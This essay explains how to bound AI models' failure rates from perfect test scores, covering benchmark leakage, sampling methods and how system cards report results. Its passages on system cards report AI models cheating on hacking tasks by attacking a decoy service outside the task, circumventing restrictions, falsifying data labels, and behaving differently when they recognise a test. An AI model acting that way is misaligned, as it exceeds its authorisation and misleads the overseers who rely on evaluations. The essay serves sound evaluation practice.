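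In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) varied only the length of the numbers in addition problems. They asked seven systems, mostly from 2025, to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every system that didn't run code fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and it usually failed because it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

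Accuracy didn't fall smoothly as the numbers got longer, so testing only the shortest and longest wouldn't have been enough. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues link this to how the model receives numbers, in groups of three digits with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end.

Some of the errors followed a pattern that helps predict how the failure rate grows with problem length. Many occurred at a "close carry", a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10, where the model wrongly carried a one or forgot to carry it. For several models, each close carry had roughly the same independent chance c of causing an error, so a problem with m close carries has a failure rate of about 1 − (1 − c)^m.

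Suppose c is 0.1% and there are no other errors. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers contain about 600, and the model has a 55% chance of answering all 1,000 correctly. A typical addition of 75-digit numbers has 15 close carries, and the model fails on 1.5% of them, 25 times its failure rate on the short additions. The density ratio can't be used to estimate the higher rate from the lower one, because the short test contains no 75-digit numbers. An analyst who trusts the formula can make that estimate, but the formula leaves out the other common error, misaligning the two numbers, which may rarely appear in short sums.

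### Test questions in the training data

A model can also get a perfect score because it has seen the test. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They examined four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with the benchmark's own answer, and neither had been in the input.

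Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. It also reproduced 96.3% of the problems along with their reference solutions, in one case including the original's misspelling of "example". Two of the other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, reproduced 9.1% and 6.7%.

If the 164 problems were random draws from a larger supply, 164 correct answers would put the failure rate below 1.8%. But only six of the problems show no sign of a leak by this test, and six correct answers would only put the failure rate below 39%. Even that limit may be too low, because Qin and colleagues point out that a model can have seen a problem without reproducing it.

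They also report that counting every leaked problem as wrong lowers the model's score from 100% to 3.66%. The drop shows how much of the result could be due to memory, but 3.66% isn't an estimate of the model's ability, because the model might have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much exposure raises a score by controlling the exposure. Each of 2,048 programming tasks offered four plausible choices, and the model could work out the right one only from a private fact that the task didn't mention. Singh trained two versions of each model, each with the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task, one version had seen the fact and the other hadn't.

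Without the fact, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost as large when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks had a different structure. So rewording a leaked benchmark doesn't necessarily remove the advantage. The tasks were artificial, though, and the training repeated each record 32 times, so these figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks.

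Qin and colleagues also compared two newer models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models' familiarity with the originals could plausibly explain the drops, but as with GSM-Symbolic, the modified tasks may be harder. A music task on another benchmark provided better evidence of a leak. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, although the task had never mentioned them.

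Keeping the questions secret makes leaks less likely. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests models in an environment it controls, on data their developers can't see. Another safeguard is to draw the questions from a generator after training has finished. The bound on the model's error rate across the generator's questions then holds even if the model has memorised some of them, because memorised questions turn up in the sample only in proportion to their share of the generator's output.

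The bound on the error rate may still be weaker for use than for the test. Suppose the model has memorised half the generator's possible questions, while users ask only questions that it hasn't memorised. If users' questions resemble the other half of the generator's questions, questions of that kind are twice as common in use as in the test, so W is 2 and the bound after 1,000 correct answers is 0.60%.

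## Showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand

A perfect score on 1,000 questions can't establish that a model fails less than once in 1,000, even on new questions from the same generator. Showing this takes more questions, and each tenfold reduction in the target failure rate multiplies the required number by ten. A 95% upper bound of 0.01% takes 29,956 answers without a failure, and a bound of 0.001% (five nines) takes 299,572.

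### What brute force costs

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 per question less than 18 months later. The table applies both prices to tests without a failure and adds the time a person would need to mark the answers at 30 seconds each.

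| Target for the 95% bound | Correct answers needed | Cost at $0.30 each | Cost at $0.0004 each | Marking by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $899 | $1.20 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $8,987 | $12 | 250 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | $89,872 | $120 | 2,496 hours |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | $898,719 | $1,198 | 24,964 hours |

These prices are only a rough guide. School arithmetic takes less reasoning than graduate-level science, but the model under test may cost far more per answer than the cheapest one that scores 75%. Prices also fall at different rates on different benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500, a mathematics benchmark, and 3.23-fold for AIME 2024. Roodman and Bye's overall figure is 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys ten times as many answers after about 11 months, so it supports a bound ten times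 lower.

Human labour is now the larger expense. Marking 299,572 answers by hand would take more than a year of full-time work, and writing the questions at five minutes each would take about 12 years. The arithmetic templates remove both tasks because a program writes the questions and each template comes with a formula for the correct answer. For the remora template, the answer is 100 divided by a number the program picks for each question.

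If the answer key is wrong for one question in 10,000, a flawless model will appear to fail about 30 times in 299,572 questions. A person can easily check those 30 answers, but has to do so before anyone reports a failure rate.

Measuring a low failure rate takes many more questions than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 0.001% with a standard error of 0.0001% takes ten million questions. That is 33 times as many as it takes to show that the rate is below 0.001% when every answer is correct.

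### Why testing couldn't certify aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three times as long, without a single failure.

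Flight software handles at least ten inputs a second, which is part of the difficulty. A ten-hour mission has at least 360,000 inputs, so the target is fewer than three failures per quadrillion (10^15) inputs. Butler and Finelli acknowledged an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

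A language model that answers separate questions is closer to that exception than to flight software. Testers don't have to wait for users to ask the questions, and they can run many copies of the model at once. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one question in a billion would take about three billion correct answers, which would cost $1.2 million at the lower price above. That is expensive but possible if a program can write the questions and mark the answers. Butler and Finelli warned that deciding whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

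One failure in a billion questions is also a much weaker standard than one in a billion missions. If a task takes a model 1,000 steps and any wrong step ruins it, a failure rate of one in a billion steps ruins one task in a million.

Butler and Finelli examined two popular proposals for reaching such targets with less testing. One was to fix bugs as they appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. They fitted a line to data from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% to 0.08% per input over six stages of debugging. According to the fit, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

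The other proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two fail together about three times in a trillion. But nobody can confirm independence at that level without the testing that voting was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

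Voting among a language model's own answers has the same weakness. On the remora template, Kim and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had a failure rate of 0.150% with a vote among four answers and 0.0614% with a vote among 16. If every answer to every question had the same independent chance of being wrong, the vote among 16 would fail less than once in a billion questions. The actual rate is far higher because the model gets some questions wrong most of the time, and extra votes don't help with those.

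*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine random test results with the distribution of inputs and prior assumptions about the software. Readers who accept those assumptions can use them in place of some trials.

### Sampling more often where failures occur

The clustering of failures that makes voting less helpful than hoped can make testing more efficient. Kim and colleagues asked their three models every question in each template and counted the failures for each value of each blank. In the three cases below, a single value accounted for most of the failures.

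| Model | Template and value | Share of questions | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Sugar and water in a drink, with 1 as the water term of the ratio | 6.7% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b-low | Juggler's balls, with 2/7 of them blue | 3.2% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (a small Google model) | Fruit harvest, with a field of 35 units | 11.1% | 81% |

The mistakes often had an identifiable cause. Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons when the question required no conversion, and Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

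Importance sampling uses this pattern by asking the questions that are likelier to cause failures more often, then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose one blank takes 20 values equally often, and a model fails on 0.5% of questions with one particular value and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.025%. A random test of 1,000 questions would produce 0.25 failures on average, and usually none.

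Now suppose the analyst gives half of the 1,000 questions the troublesome value. The test will have 2.5 failures on average. Such questions make up 50% of the test but only 5% of the generator's output, so each failure counts as 5%/50%, or a tenth of a failure. The estimate therefore averages 2.5 × 0.1/1,000, or 0.025%, which is the true failure rate.

In general, the analyst draws questions from a new distribution Q instead of the original distribution P, and weights each failure by P/Q:

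estimated failure rate = (sum of P/Q over the failed questions)/n.

The average of this estimate over repeated tests equals the true rate, as long as Q gives some probability to every question the model can fail. In the example, importance sampling reaches a given precision with a tenth as many questions.

The analyst usually doesn't know in advance which values cause trouble. Kim and colleagues found them with the cross-entropy method, which learns Q in rounds:

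1. Start by drawing every value of every blank equally often.
2. Ask a batch of questions and keep the ones that the model fails.
3. For each blank, calculate how the failures divide among its values, using the weights P/Q.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, then estimate the failure rate with the weighted formula.

If all the failures share one value out of 20 and every round finds at least one failure, the probability of drawing that value rises from 5% to 67%.

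The early failures may be a poor guide to where the other failures are. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that when Q gives some failures too little probability, their weights can become so large that a single failure dominates the estimate. If the test misses those failures altogether, the estimate is too low. Kim and colleagues limit the weights by drawing a fixed share of the final questions, λ, from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, which is 10 for the smallest share they used.

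### How much the method saved

The headline result, a 156-fold saving in the number of questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit template, was exceptional. With the same λ of 0.1 and the largest number of votes reported for each model, the median saving over the 17 measurable pairs of model and template was 4.6-fold, and the second largest was 17-fold. The 156-fold saving also depended on taking a vote over 16 answers. It fell to 2.75-fold with eight answers and almost vanished with four. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the failures that recur every time, which are the ones the method can learn to find.

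The savings are believable because Kim and colleagues could check them. They had stored 16 to 40 answers to every question, so they could calculate the failure rate in those answers almost exactly and see how often their 99% intervals contained it. They counted a saving only if at least 98 of 100 intervals contained that rate. An analyst using the method on a new model can't make this check without running the exhaustive test that the method is meant to avoid. The intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when a few failures carry most of the weight.

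For pairs with enough failures, the estimates are very precise. On the remora template, with 16 votes, the 99% interval for the failure rate was 0.0235% to 0.0273% for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.0599% to 0.0629% for Qwen, so gpt-oss-20b-low is almost certainly better on this template. Each estimate used a million sampled questions with 16 votes apiece, drawn from stored answers. Generating 16 million fresh answers instead would cost $6,400 at $0.0004 each.

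### What a perfect run teaches the method

The cross-entropy method uses the failures in each batch to update its sampling distribution, so a batch without failures leaves the distribution unchanged. If every batch is perfect, the distribution never changes, and importance sampling is equivalent to ordinary random testing. For the running example, the bound stays at 0.299%.

The method needs at least one failure before it can start learning. At gpt-oss-20b-low's failure rate of 0.0254%, it takes about 11,800 questions to have a 95% chance of finding one. The smallest setting that Kim and colleagues used, ten batches of 500 questions, would produce no failures 28% of the time at that rate, and 95% of the time at a failure rate of 0.001%.

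This happened in the study itself. Nine of the 27 pairs of model and template had no failures at all with eight votes, and a tenth had failures with four votes but none with eight or 16. The lowest rate that Kim and colleagues estimated from observed failures was 0.017%, about one in 5,900. Despite the paper's title, the only results in the five-nines range are for pairs with no failures, and they come from the exact binomial bound. After a million draws, its two-sided 99% version gives an upper limit of 0.00053%. (Those draws came from the stored answers, so strictly speaking the limit describes the store. A million fresh answers would be better evidence about the model.)

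An analyst might try to get around the problem by learning Q from a weaker model, or from single answers instead of votes, and then testing the stronger system on the questions that look hardest. This is a good way to find failures, but if the stronger system makes no mistakes, the guaranteed bound gets worse. The bound grows with the largest ratio between the original distribution and the test distribution, as it does when users' questions differ from the test's. Here that ratio can be as high as 1/λ, where λ is the share of questions drawn from the original distribution. After 1,000 correct answers, the bound is 0.60% if that share is half and 3.0% if it is a tenth. To claim a lower figure, the analyst has to assume that the two systems fail on similar questions, and the perfect run provides no evidence for this.

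### Learning from near misses

Other methods use answers that came close to failing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Each case gets a score for how close the model is to failing. At each stage, the program discards the cases that score below a threshold, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. If one case in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through six thresholds, the failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million, even though no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten.

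Parulekar and Liu applied this to models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was a particular rare one, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searches over input texts often found no examples of the rarest tokens, so they gave an estimate of zero. Splitting produced fewer zeros because it worked on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, which can change in small steps, unlike text. But the method requires access to those activations and a statistical model of their distribution, and errors in the statistical model bias the estimate.

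Researchers have also applied rare-event methods to the randomness in a model's outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to each prompt in a test set. For most prompts, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards partly written responses that look likely to end in failure. They too use the model's internal representations to identify these responses.

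These methods estimate a failure rate but don't give the kind of guarantee that the exact bound does. If the score shows no warning of some kind of failure, the estimate can be far too low with no sign of the error.

### Testing every case in a range

When the set of possible questions is small enough, an analyst can ask them all. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) measured what he calls the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. When told to reply with only the answer, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126. It got every product up to 126 × 126 right but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

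Other tasks had much shorter horizons. GPT-5.2 could tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even in every string of up to four binary digits, but it got the five-digit string 11000 wrong. It could also tell whether the brackets were balanced in every string of up to ten, but it accepted an unbalanced string of 11.

The horizon of 126 covers 15,876 products. Because all of them were tested, there is no sampling error over inputs, and the failure rate within the range is zero under the test conditions. If they had been a random sample from a larger set, the exact upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.019%. A random sample could easily have missed the mistake just outside the range, at 127 × 82. If that were the only wrong product up to 127 × 127, a random test of 1,000 different products from this larger range would miss it 94% of the time.

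The result depends on the test conditions. Sato fixed the wording of the prompt and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Across five wordings of the multiplication prompt, the horizon of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct ranged from 26 to 43. Sato recommends trying several wordings and using the lowest result in safety-critical work. Small numerical differences between the test computer and the one in use can also occasionally change an answer.

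If the model picks its words at random, asking each question once is no longer conclusive. The remora template has 10 names, 3 kinds of fish and 3,000 combinations of the numerical settings, which makes 90,000 possible questions. Asking each of them once would cost $36 at the lower price above. If every answer were correct, that would prove that no question makes the model fail every time, but some answers could have been lucky, as with any fixed list. The usual 95% bound on the average failure rate would still apply, and it would be 0.0033%.

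The range can't be extended very far either. Testing all products up to 999 × 999 would take about a million questions and cost $400. For binary strings, each extra digit doubles the number of cases, so testing every string of up to 30 digits would take over two billion questions and cost about $860,000. Sato doubts that faster computation can keep up with this growth, and suggests that a real solution will need mathematical proof. The horizon also provides no bound for larger problems, since it ends where the model is known to fail.

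### Bounds from the model's own probabilities

Random outputs are a problem only if the analyst can't see how likely each output was. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use these response probabilities to bound the chance of a harmful response to one fixed prompt in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*.

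The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token. Searching the whole tree is impossible, but the probability of each harmful response found is known, and the sum of those probabilities can't exceed the total chance of harm. The sum is therefore a certain lower bound on that chance, with no confidence level needed, as long as the program that labels responses as harmful is right. To find harmful branches quickly, the search compares the model's activations with a pattern calculated from 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses.

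In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. As a crude test, they counted a response as harmful if it named any of three acids. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was 0% to 5.2%. The tree search showed that the probability of a harmful response was at least 0.00004%. If that were the true rate, ordinary sampling would need over two million responses on average to find a harmful one.

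The lower bound can disprove a claim that harmful responses never occur, or that they are rarer than some stated rate. It can't show that they are rare, because the unexplored branches may contain many more of them. For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues still rely on Clopper–Pearson, and their limit of 5.2% is high because the budget allowed only about 70 responses.

The method also requires the next-token probabilities and the internal activations. The developer and anyone who can run an open model have both, but an outside tester who receives only text has neither.

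For short answers, the same idea can give an upper bound on the chance of failure. Suppose a model must reply with only a number. The analyst gives it the question followed by the correct answer and records the probability of each token in that answer. If the product of these probabilities is 99.9999%, the chance of failing on that question is at most one in a million. It may be lower, since the model could also write the same number in another way, such as with a comma. This method doesn't work well for a model that reasons at length first, because a huge number of texts can lead to the right answer.

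These probabilities hardly improve the bound on the failure rate across all the generator's questions. Suppose the analyst finds a failure chance of at most one in a million on each of 1,000 random questions. The analyst can then be 95% confident that at most 0.2991% of the generator's questions have a higher chance of failure, but the model might always fail on those. The bound on the overall failure rate is therefore 0.2991% plus at most one in a million from the rest, or 0.2992%.

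Reading the probabilities for every question in a finite range would remove both kinds of uncertainty. Sato used a similar shortcut to check multiplication, giving the model each problem with its correct answer and testing in a single pass whether the model would have chosen every token of that answer. An optimised version checked all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in about 11 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

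## How to report a perfect score

Few tests are large enough to show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. Most perfect scores come from a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and a reader who sees only "100%" can't calculate a bound on the failure rate. Adding the missing details would take little work, because the testers usually know them already.

### What to include

The most important item to report is the count, "1,000 of 1,000 correct". A percentage doesn't show the size of the test and may be rounded. For example, a model with one mistake in 3,000 answers scores 100.0% to one decimal place.

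The report should also account for questions without a verdict. If the marking program can't decide on 40 of the 1,000 answers, the result is 960 of 960, with 40 unmarked. The bound calculated from the marked answers rises only from 0.299% to 0.312%, but if all 40 unmarked answers were wrong, the model would have failed on 4% of the questions. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a paper on automated judges of harmful behaviour, sets a good example by giving each judge's own denominator and not counting an abstention as "no harm".

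A report of a perfect score should state the upper bound on the error rate, the method used to calculate it, the confidence level, and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. For 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.299% if one-sided and 0.368% if two-sided.

The reader also needs to know how the testers drew the questions, what they counted as a trial, how often they ran the test and how they marked the answers. Each can change the bound. It could be as high as 2.95% if the questions were ten variants of each of 100 templates. It would be about 0.46% if the testers picked the best of five runs, and 0.37% if the marker caught only 80% of wrong answers.

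If the testers fixed an acceptable failure rate beforehand, the report should give that too.

For the running example, a good report might read:

> The model answered 1,000 of 1,000 questions correctly. The testers drew the questions independently at random from the generator after training had finished, and asked each one once in a new conversation. A program graded all 1,000 answers against the generator's answer key. The testers ran the test once and tried no other version of the model. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.299%, below the 0.5% limit the testers set in advance. The bound applies to new questions from this generator under the same settings, if the program marked no wrong answers as correct.

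By contrast, "The model makes no mistakes in school arithmetic" treats the observed failure rate of zero as the true rate and extends a result from one problem generator to the whole subject.

Saying "there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 0.3%" requires a prior for the failure rate. Testers who want to say this can name the prior they used.

The claim "Users will see fewer than three wrong answers per 1,000 questions" is faulty because users may ask different kinds of questions from those in the test, and because the bound applies to the average error rate, not to the number of mistakes in any one batch.

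### Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for red-team tests (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) that find no harm. Testers would fill it in once for each model and category of harm. Kaur says laboratories already hold all the data it requires, which is too optimistic for a test without failures.

| Fields | Can a zero-failure run fill them? |
|---|---|
| Harm category, testing procedure, trial unit, number of trials, number of harmful outcomes, answers per prompt, exact upper bound | Yes |
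| Smallest effect that the test should detect, power to detect it | Yes, if the testers fixed the effect beforehand, though the power to detect a given failure rate only restates the bound |
| Correlation within clusters, effective sample size, bound adjusted for clusters | No, unless the testers assume a correlation or take one from other data |
| Evidence threshold, chance of provoking harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one, evidence per trial, likelihood ratio, claim supported, whether the harm is too rare to test for | Only with further judgements or measurements on other models |
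| Similarity to real use, consistency across rewordings, resistance to unfamiliar attacks | No, these need other data or more tests |

The template asks for a correlation "estimated from the run, or an upper bound". After a perfect score, only the second option works.

Its formula for the effective sample size also needs correcting. It divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation and m is the number of answers per prompt. If testers ask 200 questions five times each, count each question as one trial, and take ρ to be 0.74, the formula gives an effective sample of about 50, a quarter of what asking each question once would give. If they ask 1,000 variants of 100 templates once each, m is 1 and the formula makes no correction. Elsewhere, Kaur correctly defines m as the cluster size.

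The fields on provoking harm are harder to fill in but valuable. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold towards the model being acceptable. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns shift the odds only 7.6-fold. So a high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a clean result convincing.

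To measure a test's success rate at eliciting harmful output, testers need a positive control, a model known to be capable of that output. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The rate may overstate how well the test works if the model being tested recognises the evaluation and behaves differently.

For the "claim supported" field, Kaur lists the sample sizes that various claims require. Shifting the odds 100-fold in favour of a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% takes 915 trials without a failure. Shifting them twofold in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% takes 1,386, so a perfect run of 1,000 supports only the first claim. Testers have to state the pair of rates alongside the claim, because the run doesn't show which pair is relevant.

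The template has no fields for marking accuracy, the number of reruns or the answers left out, and it doesn't say whether the upper bound should be one-sided. Testers would do better to fill in the first row of the table and add these items than to complete all 22 fields with guesses.

### What developers publish

Kaur also reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no document described how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

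Two system cards (developers' safety reports on their models) from September 2026 give more counts, but often not for their perfect results. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of how often models refuse harmless requests. The older Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% (± 0.01%) of them, and Fable 5.1 refused 0%, with no margin. The tables on child safety and self-harm also give margins for other results but none for an exact 0% or 100%. A Wald interval would produce this pattern. The tables don't give denominators, so readers can't calculate a better interval.

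A reader can roughly estimate the size of one test from the margin on the other model's score. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm on the claude.ai website, Fable 5 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Fable 5.1 did so 94% (± 7%) of the time. If the margin is 1.96 standard errors, it is consistent with about 50 independent conversations. A perfect score on 50 would leave an upper bound of 5.8% on Fable 5's failure rate. It would also be weak evidence that Fable 5 is better, because if the two models were equally good and made three mistakes between them, the same model would make all three about a quarter of the time.

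Elsewhere the card reports that an automated attacker run by the security company Gray Swan got useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both harmless and harmful applications. If the harmful queries count as independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate for them is 2.95%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers adapted their attacks as they went, so those requests can't be counted as 6,500 independent trials. Anthropic sensibly doesn't calculate a failure rate from them.

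OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model works on very hard hacking problems and can cheat by attacking a decoy service outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases at its highest effort setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The card doesn't give the number of attempts, but warns that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real settings. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the result as "0% of cases" without this warning.

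Missing counts also make the card's table of workplace tests hard to interpret. Under the default settings, Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.2% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. Sol's figure could mean one circumvention in 500 cases or ten in 5,000. If Astra had none, its upper bound would be 0.60% with 500 cases and 0.06% with 5,000.

Where OpenAI does give counts, readers can calculate a bound and see its limits:

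- In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the monitor never gave Astra its most serious flag. The bound on the rate of such flags is 0.0055%. The bound on the misbehaviour itself would be higher if the monitor misses cases.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found no false data labels in 20,000 runs of a simulated research task whose instructions explained the harm that false labels would do. The bound is 0.015%, but only for that task with those instructions. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo considered low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence in any case, partly because Astra often showed signs of knowing that it was in a test.

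A perfect score can also be bad news. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Anthropic describes three ways of scoring that benchmark, so readers need to know which one was used. If each of the benchmark's 41 flaws counts as one trial, the model could still fail on up to 7.0% of similar flaws.

### Better examples from research papers

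Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method that looks for faults in the parts of a simulated decision-making system. They report false alarms on 0 of 20 healthy parts, give an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, and compare that bound with the 20% tolerance they had set in advance. They add that the result doesn't mean the method never raises false alarms.

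The bound is weak, since a method that raises a false alarm for one part in ten would get 0 of 20 about 12% of the time, but Zhu and Chang report enough for readers to see this. They also explain that they count parts because they don't treat the experiment's 3.5 million or so simulated episodes as independent trials. Counting each part once per level of demand, with up to three levels, gives 0 of 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but they label this count as descriptive. Four of the system's 24 parts had too little data for the test, so Zhu and Chang recorded them as abstentions instead of passes.

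Zhu and Chang also report 0 of 20 for another check, with an upper limit of 16.8%. They label the first limit as one-sided and the second as two-sided, so readers can tell why the two differ.

In their study of Markdown formatting errors, Lee and Kang give a sample size and an interval for their 100% failure rates, and say that they left out responses cut off by the length limit. They also say that their intervals cover only uncertainty over prompts. The 180 prompts behind each rate come from filling the blanks in a single template, so the results may be less independent than the interval assumes.

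*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, shows how to report clustered data. Of its 336 records, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, with a 95% Wilson interval of 20% to 29%. Resampling whole groups of records that share a source website widens the interval to 15% to 38%. According to the paper, these figures don't estimate how often agents fail. Resampling a perfect score would give an interval of zero width, so testers would have to report the number of clusters and a bound based on that number.

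### Perfect scores in many categories

Suppose the 1,000 arithmetic questions cover 20 categories, such as fractions and percentages, with 50 random questions in each. All the answers are correct.

| Claim | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate across the 20 categories | 0.30% |
| Failure rate in one category chosen beforehand | 5.8% |
| Failure rate in every category, with all 20 separate bounds holding together | 11.3% |

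A low average failure rate can hide a weak category. A model that fails on 5% of percentage questions and no others has an average failure rate of 0.25%, and it has a 7.7% chance of answering all 50 percentage questions correctly.

If the analyst reports 5.8% for every category with a perfect score, the chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is wrong can reach 64%. The Bonferroni correction raises each bound to 1 − 0.0025^(1/50), or 11.3%. The correction matters when some categories have failures, because readers will pick out the perfect ones.

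An analyst can get tighter bounds when every category is perfect by deciding in advance to base all 20 bounds on the total number of mistakes. If any category had a failure rate above 5.8%, the chance of 1,000 correct answers would be below 5%, however good the model was in the other categories, so the 5.8% bound holds for all 20 categories at once. But a mistake in any category raises the bound for all of them, to 9.1% after one mistake and 12.1% after two, whereas the Bonferroni bound for a perfect category stays at 11.3% regardless of mistakes in the others.

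To get a bound of 0.3% for every category, the analyst would need 998 correct answers per category (19,960 in total) with the first method, or 1,995 per category (39,900 in total) with Bonferroni.

Evaluations often divide their questions into many categories. Anthropic's test of harmless requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If the prompts are spread evenly, the upper bound on the error rate for a single combination is about 112 times the overall bound. One category in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* has only five items, so a perfect score there would still leave an upper bound of 45%.

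### Two models with perfect scores

If two models answer the same 1,000 questions correctly, the result doesn't show which is better. A test of that compares the number of questions only the first model got right with the number only the second got right, and both numbers are zero.

If two models each answer all 1,000 questions correctly, the analyst can put an upper limit on how often exactly one of them is correct, and therefore on the gap between their failure rates. The exact 95% upper limit is 0.37% for a two-sided interval and 0.30% for a one-sided interval.

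If one model answers all 1,000 questions correctly, another model has to make at least six mistakes on the same questions, scoring 99.4% or lower, for the difference to be significant at the usual two-sided 5% level. A single mistake is equally likely to fall on either of two equally good models, so a score of 999 doesn't show that the second model is worse. If the models are equally good, five mistakes would all fall on the same one 6.3% of the time, and six would 3.1% of the time.

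Ranking models by their upper bounds would be misleading too. A model with 10,000 correct answers out of 10,000 has a bound of 0.03%, a tenth of the bound for 1,000 out of 1,000, because its testers asked more questions. The smaller bound doesn't show that the model fails less often.

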